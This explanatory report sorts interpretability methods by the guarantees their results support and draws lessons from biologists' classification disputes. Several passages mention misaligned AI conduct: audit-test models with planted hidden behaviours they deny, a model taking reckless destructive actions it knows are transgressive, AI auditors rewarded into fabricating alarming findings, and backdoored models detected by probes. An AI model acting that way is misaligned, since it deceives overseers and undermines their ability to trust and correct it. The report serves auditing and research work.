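# Classifying Interpretability Methods by the Guarantees They Give

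## What interpretability methods do and what a guarantee is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model and how this produces the model's behaviour. The field exists because of how engineers make neural networks, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the network's weights, until the network does well on its training data. People therefore specify how models learn, but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

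Researchers have developed dozens of interpretability methods, and the results come in very different forms. One method produces a map of the words in a prompt that mattered most, another an accuracy figure, and another a diagram of connected network parts. The methods can be classified in many ways. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention divisions into causal and correlational, supervised and unsupervised, and bottom-up and top-down methods. The choice of classification matters most to people who have to decide what to believe about a model based on experiments they did not run.

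### Activations, layers, components and directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector. The vector after layer 10 is therefore the starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs in the first ten layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

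Activations are the numbers that the network computes while processing a particular input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can single out, such as an attention head, an MLP or one neuron in an MLP.

An activation vector with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is another list of 4,000 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives how far the activation points along the direction. In three dimensions, the activation (2, −1, 0.5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) give 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.4.

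Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and adding that direction to the activations pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces. The direction, or other structure, that corresponds to a concept is usually called a feature.

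### Seven methods that recur

Gradient saliency explains a single output by taking its derivative with respect to each part of the input, such as a pixel or a token, and highlighting the parts where a tiny change would affect the output most. The resulting map does not show the steps between input and output.

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A researcher collects one layer's activations for many labelled inputs and fits a weighted sum of those activations to predict the label.

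A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to push the output towards some behaviour. They often compute it by taking the average activation on examples of the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples without it. They then replace an activation h with h + αv, where v is the vector and α sets the strength. Researchers have used this method to make models more or less likely to refuse requests.

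Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", copy one component's activations from the second run into the first, and let the rest of the first run proceed. How far the output shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome" measures that component's effect.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activations with zeros or their average. If the behaviour gets worse, the component contributed to it on the inputs tested. If nothing changes, the component may still matter, because other parts of the network can compensate.

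A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. It approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. The features have no labels, so a person or another AI model has to work out what each one stands for, usually from the texts on which it is most active.

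Circuit discovery is the search for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that produces a given behaviour. One algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output and patches one connection at a time. It deletes a connection if patching it changes the task score by less than a set threshold, and the remaining connections form the circuit.

### What an alignment audit is

A model is aligned to the extent that its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended goals or behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition and build 56 models for testing auditing tools. Each model has one planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, that it does not admit to when asked. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. For example,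 an auditor can write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. White-box tools, such as SAEs and steering vectors, need access to the model's internals.

Developers audit models before releasing them, and *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that they increasingly use AI systems as the auditors. Outside organisations have also begun to take part. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four that are to evaluate the alignment of its models independently (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). Evidence from models' internals has become more important in this work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two reasons for this at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. More capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigations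 of an incident often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

People who rely on an audit usually see only a sentence or two about each finding. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Quite different experiments could support such a statement. Researchers might only have found a pattern in the activations that tends to accompany wrongdoing, or they might also have suppressed the pattern and seen the model behave differently. Only the second result would give a reader reason to expect that changing the pattern would change the behaviour. One safeguard is to confirm a finding by other means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders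 Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) when they applied a new method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

Research papers often leave the same room for misreading. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, reported in *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. These are only possible overstatements, since the count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and the researchers attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings. AI auditors have overstated their results more crudely. Under the first two reward schemes that Rosu and Wang tried, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. A later scheme, which compared pairs of investigations, was harder to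 exploit.

Some evaluators now want results reported with the limits of the evidence. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) calls for evaluations to state which claims about deployment their evidence supports. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains what the company's tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can each reveal and where each falls short.

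### The guarantee record

In this report, a guarantee is what you can justifiably conclude about a model from a method's result, together with the assumptions the conclusion depends on and the range of inputs it applies to. A guarantee can be weak, such as an average effect over 200 prompts, or strong, such as a mathematical proof that covers every input in a defined set.

A guarantee record describes a guarantee in six entries. It covers one use of a method rather than the method in general, because two probes trained and tested differently can support different conclusions.

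The claim comes first, and it must be precise enough to identify the measurement that would settle it. In statistics, the estimand is the quantity that would answer a question. Joshi and colleagues urge interpretability researchers to name theirs, because a question like "What does this head do?" doesn't specify one. For example, one estimand is how accurately a concept can be decoded from a layer, and another is how much the output changes when someone alters the concept in that layer.

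Methods also differ in whether they give evidence of association, intervention or counterfactuals, the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Only observing the model gives evidence of association, while changing something and measuring the effect gives evidence from intervention.

The third entry is faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches the model. An SAE, for example, only approximates the activations it rewrites. Researchers can test the approximation by putting the rewritten activations back into the model and measuring how much its performance drops.

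The record then lists which rival explanations the evidence rules out and which it does not. For example, if patching one group of components restores a behaviour, patching a different group might restore it too, so the experiment does not show that the first group is the only mechanism. An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions, ignoring differences that do not matter.

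The inputs covered are the prompts or data for which the claim has support. This entry needs particular care because results often fail to carry over to other inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stopped working when someone paraphrased the prompt, and probes that failed on data unlike their training data.

The last item is the assumptions, the things that must be true for the claim to follow but that the experiment did not check. For example, anyone who treats an SAE's features as the model's own units assumes that the activations are sums of a few directions.

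### A record for a sentiment probe

Suppose a researcher runs a language model on several thousand film reviews, half positive and half negative. The researcher saves the activations of one layer at the last token of each review and trains a linear probe on most of them. The probe correctly labels 92% of the remaining reviews.

| Entry | Sentiment probe on one layer |
|---|---|
| Claim | A weighted sum of this layer's activations predicts whether a review is positive or negative, with 92% accuracy |
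| Kind of causal evidence | Association; the researcher changed nothing in the model |
| Closeness of match | 92% agreement between the probe and the labels; no measurement of agreement with the model's own computation |
| Rival explanations excluded | Guesswork, which would give about 50%. Still open: the probe relies on something that accompanies sentiment, such as genre; later layers ignore the information |
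| Inputs covered | Film reviews from the same source as the test reviews |
| Assumptions | Correct labels; no overlap between training and test reviews; test reviews typical of their source |

The result supports the conclusion that sentiment can be decoded here, meaning that the label can be predicted from these activations on reviews of this kind. It does not support the conclusion that the model uses sentiment here, because a layer can carry information that no later step uses, and the probe would still score 92%.

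Further experiments would change particular entries. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing against probes on random representations, which the researcher could get here from a network with random weights. If a probe on that network did almost as well, the words of the review would be reaching the layer more or less unprocessed, and the 92% would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

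Amnesic probing adds an intervention. The researcher subtracts from each activation the part that lies along the probe's direction, then lets the model continue running. If the model then does worse at a task that depends on sentiment, such as continuing a review in the same tone, this is some evidence that it uses the information along that direction. The evidence is weaker if the subtraction also damaged information about other concepts. Unchanged performance would show little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

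Decodability is sometimes all a user of the evidence needs. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected when a model with a planted backdoor was in its harmful mode. The probes scored over 99% on AUROC, a measure of how reliably a detector ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, where 50% is chance. An alarm can work using such a signal even if the signal plays no part in causing the behaviour.

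### Three ways of sorting the methods

Sorting by ancestry groups methods by the earlier algorithms they came from. SAEs, for example, grew out of the sparse coding that researchers applied to natural images in the 1990s. Sorting by object groups methods by what they explain, which may be an input, a component, an internal feature or a training example. Sorting by guarantee groups uses of methods by the conclusions about the model that their records support.

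## What biologists learned about classifying by likeness, ancestry and function

Biologists had to choose between ancestry and other ways of sorting long before anyone studied the insides of AI models. Between roughly 1960 and 1990, biologists in systematics, the field that classifies organisms, split into three schools. The schools agreed on most of the facts about the animals and plants they studied but disagreed about what a classification should record, so they put the same animals in different groups.

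Pheneticists grouped organisms by overall measured similarity. Cladists accepted only groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. Evolutionary taxonomists, whose approach was the oldest, considered both descent and how much each lineage had changed since it split from its relatives.

### A lizard, a crocodile and a bird

The table below lists ten traits of a typical lizard, crocodile and bird. It also includes a salamander, a more distant relative, because cladists need an outside animal for comparison.

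| Trait | Salamander | Lizard | Crocodile | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Amnion (a membrane around the embryo) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Teeth | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Long bony tail | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Walks on four legs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Four or more fingers on each front limb | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Feathers | no | no | no | yes |
| Keeps warm by its own metabolism | no | no | no | yes |
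| Heart fully divided into four chambers | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gizzard (a muscular grinding stomach) | no | no | yes | yes |

Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath set out the phenetic approach in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). They distrusted guesses about ancestry, which often had no fossils to support them, and wanted a procedure that any taxonomist could repeat. A pheneticist records as many traits as possible, gives them equal weight, computes a similarity score for every pair of organisms, and uses a clustering algorithm to join the most similar ones first. The simplest score is the share of traits on which two organisms match. The lizard and the crocodile match on eight of the ten traits (0.8), the crocodile and the bird on four (0.4), and the lizard and the bird on two (0.2). The algorithm therefore joins the lizard with the crocodile and adds the bird later.

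This result depends on how one counts traits. Suppose a taxonomist counts the bird's missing teeth, short tail, two-legged walk, reduced fingers and feathers as a single trait, because all are parts of one adaptation to flight. Six traits remain, and the crocodile matches the lizard on four of them and the bird on four. According to the evolution textbook Frozen Evolution, taxonomists get roughly the same clusters if they use many traits and the same method of analysis. But there are many ways to calculate similarity and form clusters, and choosing between them remains a problem. The philosopher John Dupré (1999) raises a more basic objection in *On the Impossibility of a Monistic Account*. Any two objects are alike and unlike in indefinitely many ways, so someone has to decide which properties are biologically interesting before the counting starts.

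Cladistics goes back to the German entomologist Willi Hennig, whose *Phylogenetic Systematics* appeared in English in 1966. Hennig's main idea was that only some similarities are evidence of close kinship. Lizards and crocodiles both have teeth, but so do salamanders, which suggests that the common ancestor of salamanders, lizards, crocodiles and birds had teeth and that birds lost them. Teeth are therefore not evidence that lizards and crocodiles are especially close relatives. Crocodiles and birds share a divided heart and a gizzard, which salamanders and lizards lack. These traits are evidence of close kinship because they probably arose in an ancestor that crocodiles and birds share and lizards do not.

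Later cladists turned this reasoning into a calculation called parsimony, which selects the tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes. If crocodiles and birds are closest relatives, the ten traits need nine changes. The backbone needs none because all four animals have it, and the other nine traits need one change each. If lizards and crocodiles are closest relatives, the heart and the gizzard must each change twice, for a total of eleven. Fossils and DNA also support the tree with nine changes. Crocodiles and birds descend from a common ancestor that lived around 250 million years ago, after the line leading to lizards had split off.

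The traditional class of reptiles contains lizards, snakes, turtles and crocodiles, but not birds. Cladists reject it because the most recent common ancestor of lizards and crocodiles is also an ancestor of birds, so the class includes an ancestor and only some of its descendants. Biologists call such a group paraphyletic. Cladists have either dropped the name "reptile" or extended it to include birds.

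Evolutionary taxonomists such as Ernst Mayr and George Gaylord Simpson kept the class. Mayr accepted the cladists' tree and objected only to using it as the sole basis for naming groups. He thought birds had changed so much since their split from crocodiles that they deserved their own class. Dupré gives the formal difference between the two schools. Both require every member of a group to descend from the same founding species. Cladists also require the group to contain all the descendants, while evolutionary taxonomists use a further criterion to decide which descendants belong. That criterion leaves room for judgement, and cladists complained that two experts could apply it to the same tree and reach different answers.

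### What a classification is for

In his 1940 essay *Taxonomy and Philosophy*, the botanist John Gilmour had proposed a way to judge such disputes. People classify things for a purpose, he argued, and some classifications serve more purposes than others. A gardener who sorts plants by flower colour can plan a border but learns little else from the groups. Someone who knows that a plant is a grass can expect narrow leaves with parallel veins, hollow stems, wind pollination and a particular kind of seed. By Gilmour's criterion, a classification is more natural when its groups support more generalisations. The criterion does not mention ancestry, so whether groups based on ancestry are natural in this sense has to be discovered by studying organisms.

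Sokal and Sneath took Gilmour's criterion as support for phenetics, because groups that share many traits should be good for predicting further traits. James Farris, a cladist, used the same criterion against them in a 1979 paper on the information content of the phylogenetic system. The whole table of traits can be reconstructed from a tree and a list of the changes on its branches. The fewer changes a tree needs, the shorter the list, so the most parsimonious tree gives the most compact description of the data. In the example above, describing the table takes nine changes if crocodiles are grouped with birds and eleven if they are grouped phenetically with lizards.

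Mayr thought that cladistic classifications lose information. Six of the nine changes happened on the line leading to birds after it split from the crocodiles, and none on the line leading to crocodiles. Putting crocodiles and birds in one group records the two new traits they share but omits the six that separate them. A separate class for birds records how much changed on their line.

Both groupings support predictions, but about different properties. Hearts almost never fossilise, but palaeontologists can infer that extinct dinosaurs had four-chambered hearts because crocodiles and birds both have them, and dinosaurs sit between the two on the evolutionary tree. Someone who knew only that a dinosaur was a "reptile" would probably guess wrong. A zookeeper about to receive an unfamiliar living reptile can expect it to need an outside source of heat, and would be badly misled by knowing that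 crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. Counting the generalisations each grouping supports can't show which is better unless people also agree which generalisations they need.

In *Contemporary Systematic Philosophies* (1970), the philosopher David Hull criticized several of the schools. He doubted that pheneticists could choose and describe traits without relying on biological theory. He also worried that the nested names of evolutionary taxonomy can hold only a little of what is known about a group's history. For example, the traditional scheme lists mammals, birds and reptiles side by side as classes, although mammals come from a line that split off before the living reptile groups separated from one another, and birds come from within the reptile part of the tree. Readers can't tell this from the list alone, because a group may be a separate class because it split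 off early, because it changed a lot, or for both reasons.

A tree diagram can show descent by its branching and the amount of change by the lengths of its branches, so the biologist Joseph Felsenstein wondered why anyone still fought over the names. Two systematists can agree on the tree and classify the organisms on it very differently, but the difference may not matter if other biologists use the tree. In 2004 he announced the founding of the "It-Doesn't-Matter-Very-Much" school of classification and remarked that systematists had already joined it by changing what they worked on.

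The entomologist Nico Franz agreed that the change was real but thought it was a mistake. *On the lack of good scientific reasons for the growing phylogeny/classification gap* (Franz 2005) counts articles from four leading journals in seven sample years between 1980 and 2004. Of the 306 articles that presented substantial new trees, 145 offered no new classification. Franz calls the count subjective, since someone had to judge what was new. The gap grew partly because molecular biologists with no interest in naming groups had begun to build trees, and partly because a long list of DNA differences is hard to turn into a verbal definition, even when it supports a branch well.

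Franz's main argument is that the trees still depend on the names. Biologists label the branches with names from older classifications, and nobody could read the trees without those labels. Most people outside the specialism never see the trees. Ecologists, conservation scientists and users of major databases, including the genetic database GenBank, look things up by name. Felsenstein's argument therefore seems right for people who have the full tree and know how to use it, but everyone else has to rely on the groups, so what the groups record matters to them.

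### Parts with the same origin and parts with the same function

Biologists also classify the parts of organisms, and grouping parts by ancestry can give different results from grouping them by function. Two parts are homologous if they derive from the same part in a common ancestor, whatever they look like or do now. They are analogous if they do the same job but arose separately. The blog post *The philosophy of classification* describes homology as a matter of identity, in contrast to similarity, which depends on the measure an observer chooses.

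The wings of birds and bats are homologous as front limbs, because both animals inherited the same arrangement of one upper arm bone, two forearm bones, a wrist and fingers from an ancestor that walked on four legs. They are only analogous as wings, because that ancestor did not fly. Bats stretch a skin membrane between very long fingers, while birds have reduced and partly fused fingers and get most of the wing's surface from feathers.

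Each description supports its own predictions. Someone who learns that a structure is a mammal's or bird's front limb can predict its bones, the muscles attached to them, much of its nerve supply and many of the genes that shape it in the embryo. Someone who learns that it is a wing can predict none of this, since insects have wings too, but can predict how it must behave in air. The lift from a wing is

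L = ½ρv²AC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, A the area of the wing and C a number that depends on its shape and angle. In level flight, lift must equal weight. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its proportions, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. With the same C, v² must double, so the animal has to fly about 1.4 times as fast to stay up. The calculation works for a bird, a bat or an aeroplane.

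Philosophers of biology have disagreed about which kind of category should take priority. Paul Griffiths argued for homology in a 1994 paper, *Cladistic Classification and Functional Explanation*. He rejected a compromise in which biologists would use functional categories at one level of explanation and categories of descent at another, and favoured an essentially cladistic view of traits. This view is attractive because homologous parts tend to share their inner workings, whereas analogous parts may perform the same function in many different ways.

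In the same year, Ron Amundson and George Lauder published *Function Without Purpose*. Several philosophers had held that a part's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. Karen Neander had argued that biologists need this idea even to say what a heart is, because a diseased heart that cannot pump is still a heart. Amundson and Lauder replied that anatomists identify hearts by homology. A malformed heart counts as a heart because it is the same part as the healthy hearts of related animals, even if it cannot pump.

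They also defended a second meaning of "function". Anatomists often ask what a part contributes to some ability of the whole animal, such as how a particular muscle helps a fish suck in prey. Philosophers call this contribution the part's causal role, and anatomists can measure it in a laboratory without knowing why the part evolved. A part may have several causal roles, and these may differ from the purpose it originally served.

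Classifying things by function is reasonable when the aim is to know what they can do, but it is a poor way to guess how they work inside. The physics of lift applies to all wings, yet it would be little help to a surgeon who had studied only birds and had to repair a bat's wing.

### Organisms that do not divide neatly

All three schools need organisms to fall into separate groups, and many do not. Dupré's essay goes through the awkward cases to test the idea that species have one correct definition. The usual candidate was the biological species concept, which Mayr championed. It defines a species as a set of organisms that can breed with one another but not with outsiders. If all organisms fitted this definition, the same classification would identify the units of evolution and let people infer the most about any given organism, because groups that cannot interbreed would evolve separately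 and come to look different.

American oaks do not fit the definition of a species as a reproductively isolated group. Several kinds have lived in the same areas for millions of years and exchanged large amounts of genetic material through hybridisation, yet they have stayed distinct. The biologist Michael Ghiselin accepted that these oaks form one large, varied species. Dupré thinks this preserves the definition but makes it less useful. People can tell the kinds of oak apart, and a single name would lose that information. The oaks also suggest that groups can evolve separately without being reproductively isolated, which removes much of the reason for adopting the definition.

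Asexual organisms raise a different problem, because each one is reproductively isolated from everything but its own ancestors and descendants. Mayr concluded that, strictly speaking, they have no species, though people still need to classify them. Hull suggested treating every such line of descent as a species. This doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce asexually but also pass genes sideways to other bacteria, so their history looks more like a net than a tree. A taxonomist who named a new species wherever two strands met would have countless species, some lasting only minutes.

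Blackberries and their relatives vary widely without sharp breaks, so biologists are unlikely to agree on where one species ends. Other species have scattered populations that rarely exchange genes but remain alike, perhaps because they live under similar conditions. Alan Templeton tried to cover cohesion from both gene exchange and similar conditions by defining species through the potential to exchange genes, to occupy the same ecological niche, or both. Dupré points out that this definition, taken literally, would again merge the oak species.

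Dupré argues for pluralism, the view that there is no single correct way to classify organisms and that different schemes suit different purposes. Critics such as Ghiselin warned that this would lead biologists to misunderstand one another. To avoid that, Dupré wants one general-purpose set of groups for communication, and would reserve the word "species" for those groups. Specialists could add their own schemes, for instance to map evolutionary history.

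Marc Ereshefsky, another pluralist, would give up the word "species" instead and have biologists say whether they mean a group that interbreeds, a group that shares a niche or a branch of the evolutionary tree. *Mystery of Mysteries* (2019) distinguishes species taxa, which are particular species such as *Homo sapiens* and *Canis familiaris*, from the species category, the supposed class that contains all of them. The category is scientifically useful only if most of its members share some feature that explains how they behave. One can therefore accept that dogs are a real group and still doubt that "species" names a single kind of thing.

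Pluralism is convincing where purposes really conflict, as they do for the oaks, but some schemes are still worse than others because a scheme can fail at the purpose it was proposed for. The long dispute gave biologists several ways to check whether a scheme achieves its purpose.

### Four tests for a classification

Gilmour's criterion leads to a test of prediction. A tester withholds a property from the people who build the groups, then guesses it for each item from the other members of its group. The groups have predictive value if these guesses are more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. If 60% of the animals in a collection are cold-blooded, always guessing "cold-blooded" is 60% accurate, so groups that give 90% accuracy beat that baseline. The withheld property must not be part of the definition of the groups, because then success would be automatic. Grouping animals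 by whether they have teeth, for instance, guarantees correct guesses about which have teeth.

**Agreement** was the pheneticists' main concern. Two people get the same items and the same written rules, and sort them separately. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because people sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the observed rate of agreement and e the rate expected by chance. If two people agree on 80 items out of 100 and chance would give 50, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck. High agreement is not enough by itself. Almost everyone can sort books by the colour of their covers, and the groups are still useless to most readers. Rules can also hide a disagreement that took place earlier, as when pheneticists obtained the same clusters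 only after settling on the same traits and the same algorithm.

A classification should also **survive new evidence**. Anatomists had usually placed turtles on an early branch of the reptile tree or near the lizards, but large genetic studies around 2012 put them closer to crocodiles and birds. Cladists had to redraw their groups. Turtles stayed in the traditional class of reptiles throughout, because its boundaries did not depend on where exactly they branched off. Such stability has a drawback, since a scheme that leaves out most discoveries will rarely need revision. Users need small corrections to cause small changes, and they need someone to keep track of those changes. Franz recommends that databases record, with each name, the author whose definition they are following. For example, Lattke in 1994 and Keller in 2000 drew the boundaries of one tribe of ants differently without changing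 its name. A database that stores both definitions lets readers see which one a given statement relies on.

The oaks and the bacteria suggest testing how a scheme handles **hybrids**, items that belong partly to several groups or fit none. A scheme passes if it has a rule for them that people can apply and that loses little information. It might let an item belong to two groups, or it might record each property separately. Putting every awkward item into one large group is also a rule, but Ghiselin's single species of oak shows how much information that can lose. The number of hybrids matters too. A few exceptions are tolerable if the scheme works for the rest, but if half the items are exceptions, the scheme probably draws its lines in the wrong places.

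These tests can conflict. Finer groups usually predict more, but they are harder to learn and apply consistently. Dupré describes deciding how finely to divide organisms into species as a balance between the information gained from smaller groups and the added complexity of the system. The right balance depends on who will use the classification and how serious a mistake would be for them.

### Where interpretability methods differ from organisms

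The tests carry over to interpretability methods more easily than the biologists' answers do. Ancestry predicts so much about animals because they inherit their traits together. A lizard gets its heart, lungs and skin from the same two parents, so evidence about the descent of one organ is evidence about the others. Researchers who invent a method can take one idea from an earlier method and leave the rest, or borrow from several unrelated methods. Attribution patching, for example, draws on both gradient methods and patching experiments, because it uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find.

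The history of methods is therefore more like that of bacteria than that of lizards and birds. Dupré thought that biologists might do better to stop classifying bacteria by evolutionary history and use a version of phenetics, with some account of which properties matter. For methods, the people who rely on the results can say which properties matter, because they know what they need to conclude about a model. Ancestry is still useful despite the borrowing, because a new method may well inherit an assumption along with an equation, and someone who knows where the equation came from has a better idea of where to look for the assumption.

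The other large difference is purpose. Nobody designed a bird's wing, so biologists have to work out what it is for from experiments and history. Inventors usually state a method's purpose in the first paragraph of their paper, but someone still has to test whether the method serves that purpose. The sentiment probe, for instance, might be responding to genre. Amundson and Lauder's idea of causal role is the more useful one here because it concerns what a part contributes, whether or not anyone intended it.

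An animal also belongs to the same species no matter who examines it, whereas a method's place in a classification by guarantee depends on the experiment. Two teams can use the same sparse autoencoder, with the same ancestry, in experiments that support different conclusions.

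## Sorting methods by ancestry and by the object they explain

To sort a method by ancestry, you find the earlier algorithm that its central equation came from and note what its inventors changed. To sort it by object, you identify what it explains and how it finds that thing. Ancestry is easier to follow through an example, and three lines of descent lead to most of the methods introduced so far (saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors).

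### From sparse coding to transcoders

The first line starts with the visual cortex of mammals, where each "simple cell" responds to an edge or bar at one angle in one small part of the visual field. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether such cells could result from an efficient way of describing natural images. Their algorithm approximates an image patch x as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ with weights aᵢ, and looks for patterns and weights that make this quantity small:

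‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the size of the weights, so it discourages using many patterns at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. On natural images, the algorithm learns patterns that look like the edges and bars that simple cells respond to.

A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, considered the case where there are more patterns than input dimensions, so the same input can have several exact descriptions. For example, a plane might have three available directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The point (1, 1) is one unit of each of the first two, or about 1.41 units of the third. Both descriptions have almost no error, so the choice depends on the penalty. If S is the absolute value, the penalty is 2 for the first description and about 1.41 for the second,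 so the algorithm chooses the second.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) applies nearly the same objective to a model's activations. The main difference is that classical sparse coding finds the weights by solving a small optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE trains an encoder that produces them in one step. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how Lee Sharkey and colleagues used SAEs on a one-layer transformer in 2023, after which Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied them to language models.

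A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an SAE is trained to reproduce the activations it receives. Both use only a few active features at a time. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and follow individual features through a step that is otherwise hard to trace. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

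All these methods assume that a few directions from a large set add up to the vector of interest. They also share some practical problems. Barez and colleagues list several for SAEs: features that never activate, duplicate features, concepts that split across several features, and feature sets that change with the random seed used in training. A transcoder has the same kind of learned feature set and sparsity penalty, so its users have good reason to check for these problems too.

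### From input gradients to attribution patching

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of a large one. Suppose a model's output equals its input x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would give this input no importance. Yet reducing x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to deal with this problem. The user chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the actual input:

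importance of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true change in the output.

Attribution patching uses gradients on a model's internals. Exact activation patching needs a separate run for each component, so testing 10,000 components takes about 10,000 runs. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed estimating all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass:

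estimated effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is a component's activation, m is the score the researcher cares about, and the clean and corrupted runs use two contrasting prompts. If the activation in the earlier example goes from 2 to 0, the score actually falls by 1. The gradient at 2 predicts no change, and the gradient at 0 predicts a fall of 2.

Attribution patching uses the same equation as saliency maps, so it has the same old fault. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a case in trained models where attribution patching scores were negatively correlated with the effects of actual patching, and it calls integrated gradients the standard fix. Circuit researchers have adopted it too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. This takes more passes than plain attribution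 patching but still scores every component at once. The paper also uses relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, another method first developed for image classifiers.

### From probes to steering vectors

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began training probes on the hidden states of neural networks in the mid-2010s, mostly to find out whether the states contained grammatical information. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to study concepts. To get a concept activation vector for "striped", a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups. The researcher can then calculate, for each zebra photograph, whether a small step along the vector would raise the model's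 score for "zebra", and report the share of photographs for which it would. This calculation uses a gradient, so the method also draws on saliency maps.

In the same year, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to change a language model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe current steering work as extending probing "from observation to intervention".

Steering also descends from word vectors, a connection Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) make in *Mechanistic?*. Word vectors became popular in 2013, when researchers found that they could solve analogies by adding and subtracting the vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Researchers usually make a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another, which is more like this arithmetic than like fitting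 a classifier.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also treat SAEs as a kind of unsupervised probe. SAEs take their equation from sparse coding, but researchers use them as they used probes, to find interpretable directions in activations. Critics had already found serious problems with probes. Many early experiments lacked proper baselines, and some probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained representations. These problems are a reason to test an SAE on a network with random weights before drawing conclusions from its features.

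### A label that partly marks a community

Methods also differ in the research community they come from. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". In its narrow technical sense, it means finding the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn input into output. Many people use it more broadly for any study of a model's internals. It can also mean work by a particular community, or all interpretability research on language models.

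Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which critics increasingly doubted. At the time, most machine learning research was about images and most interpretability research was about saliency maps. When the circuits researchers moved to language models in 2021, they met a community that already studied neurons, attention heads and probes, and had run its own workshop since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, motivated by worry about the risks of advanced AI, and they often published on forums and blogs that the older community did not read.

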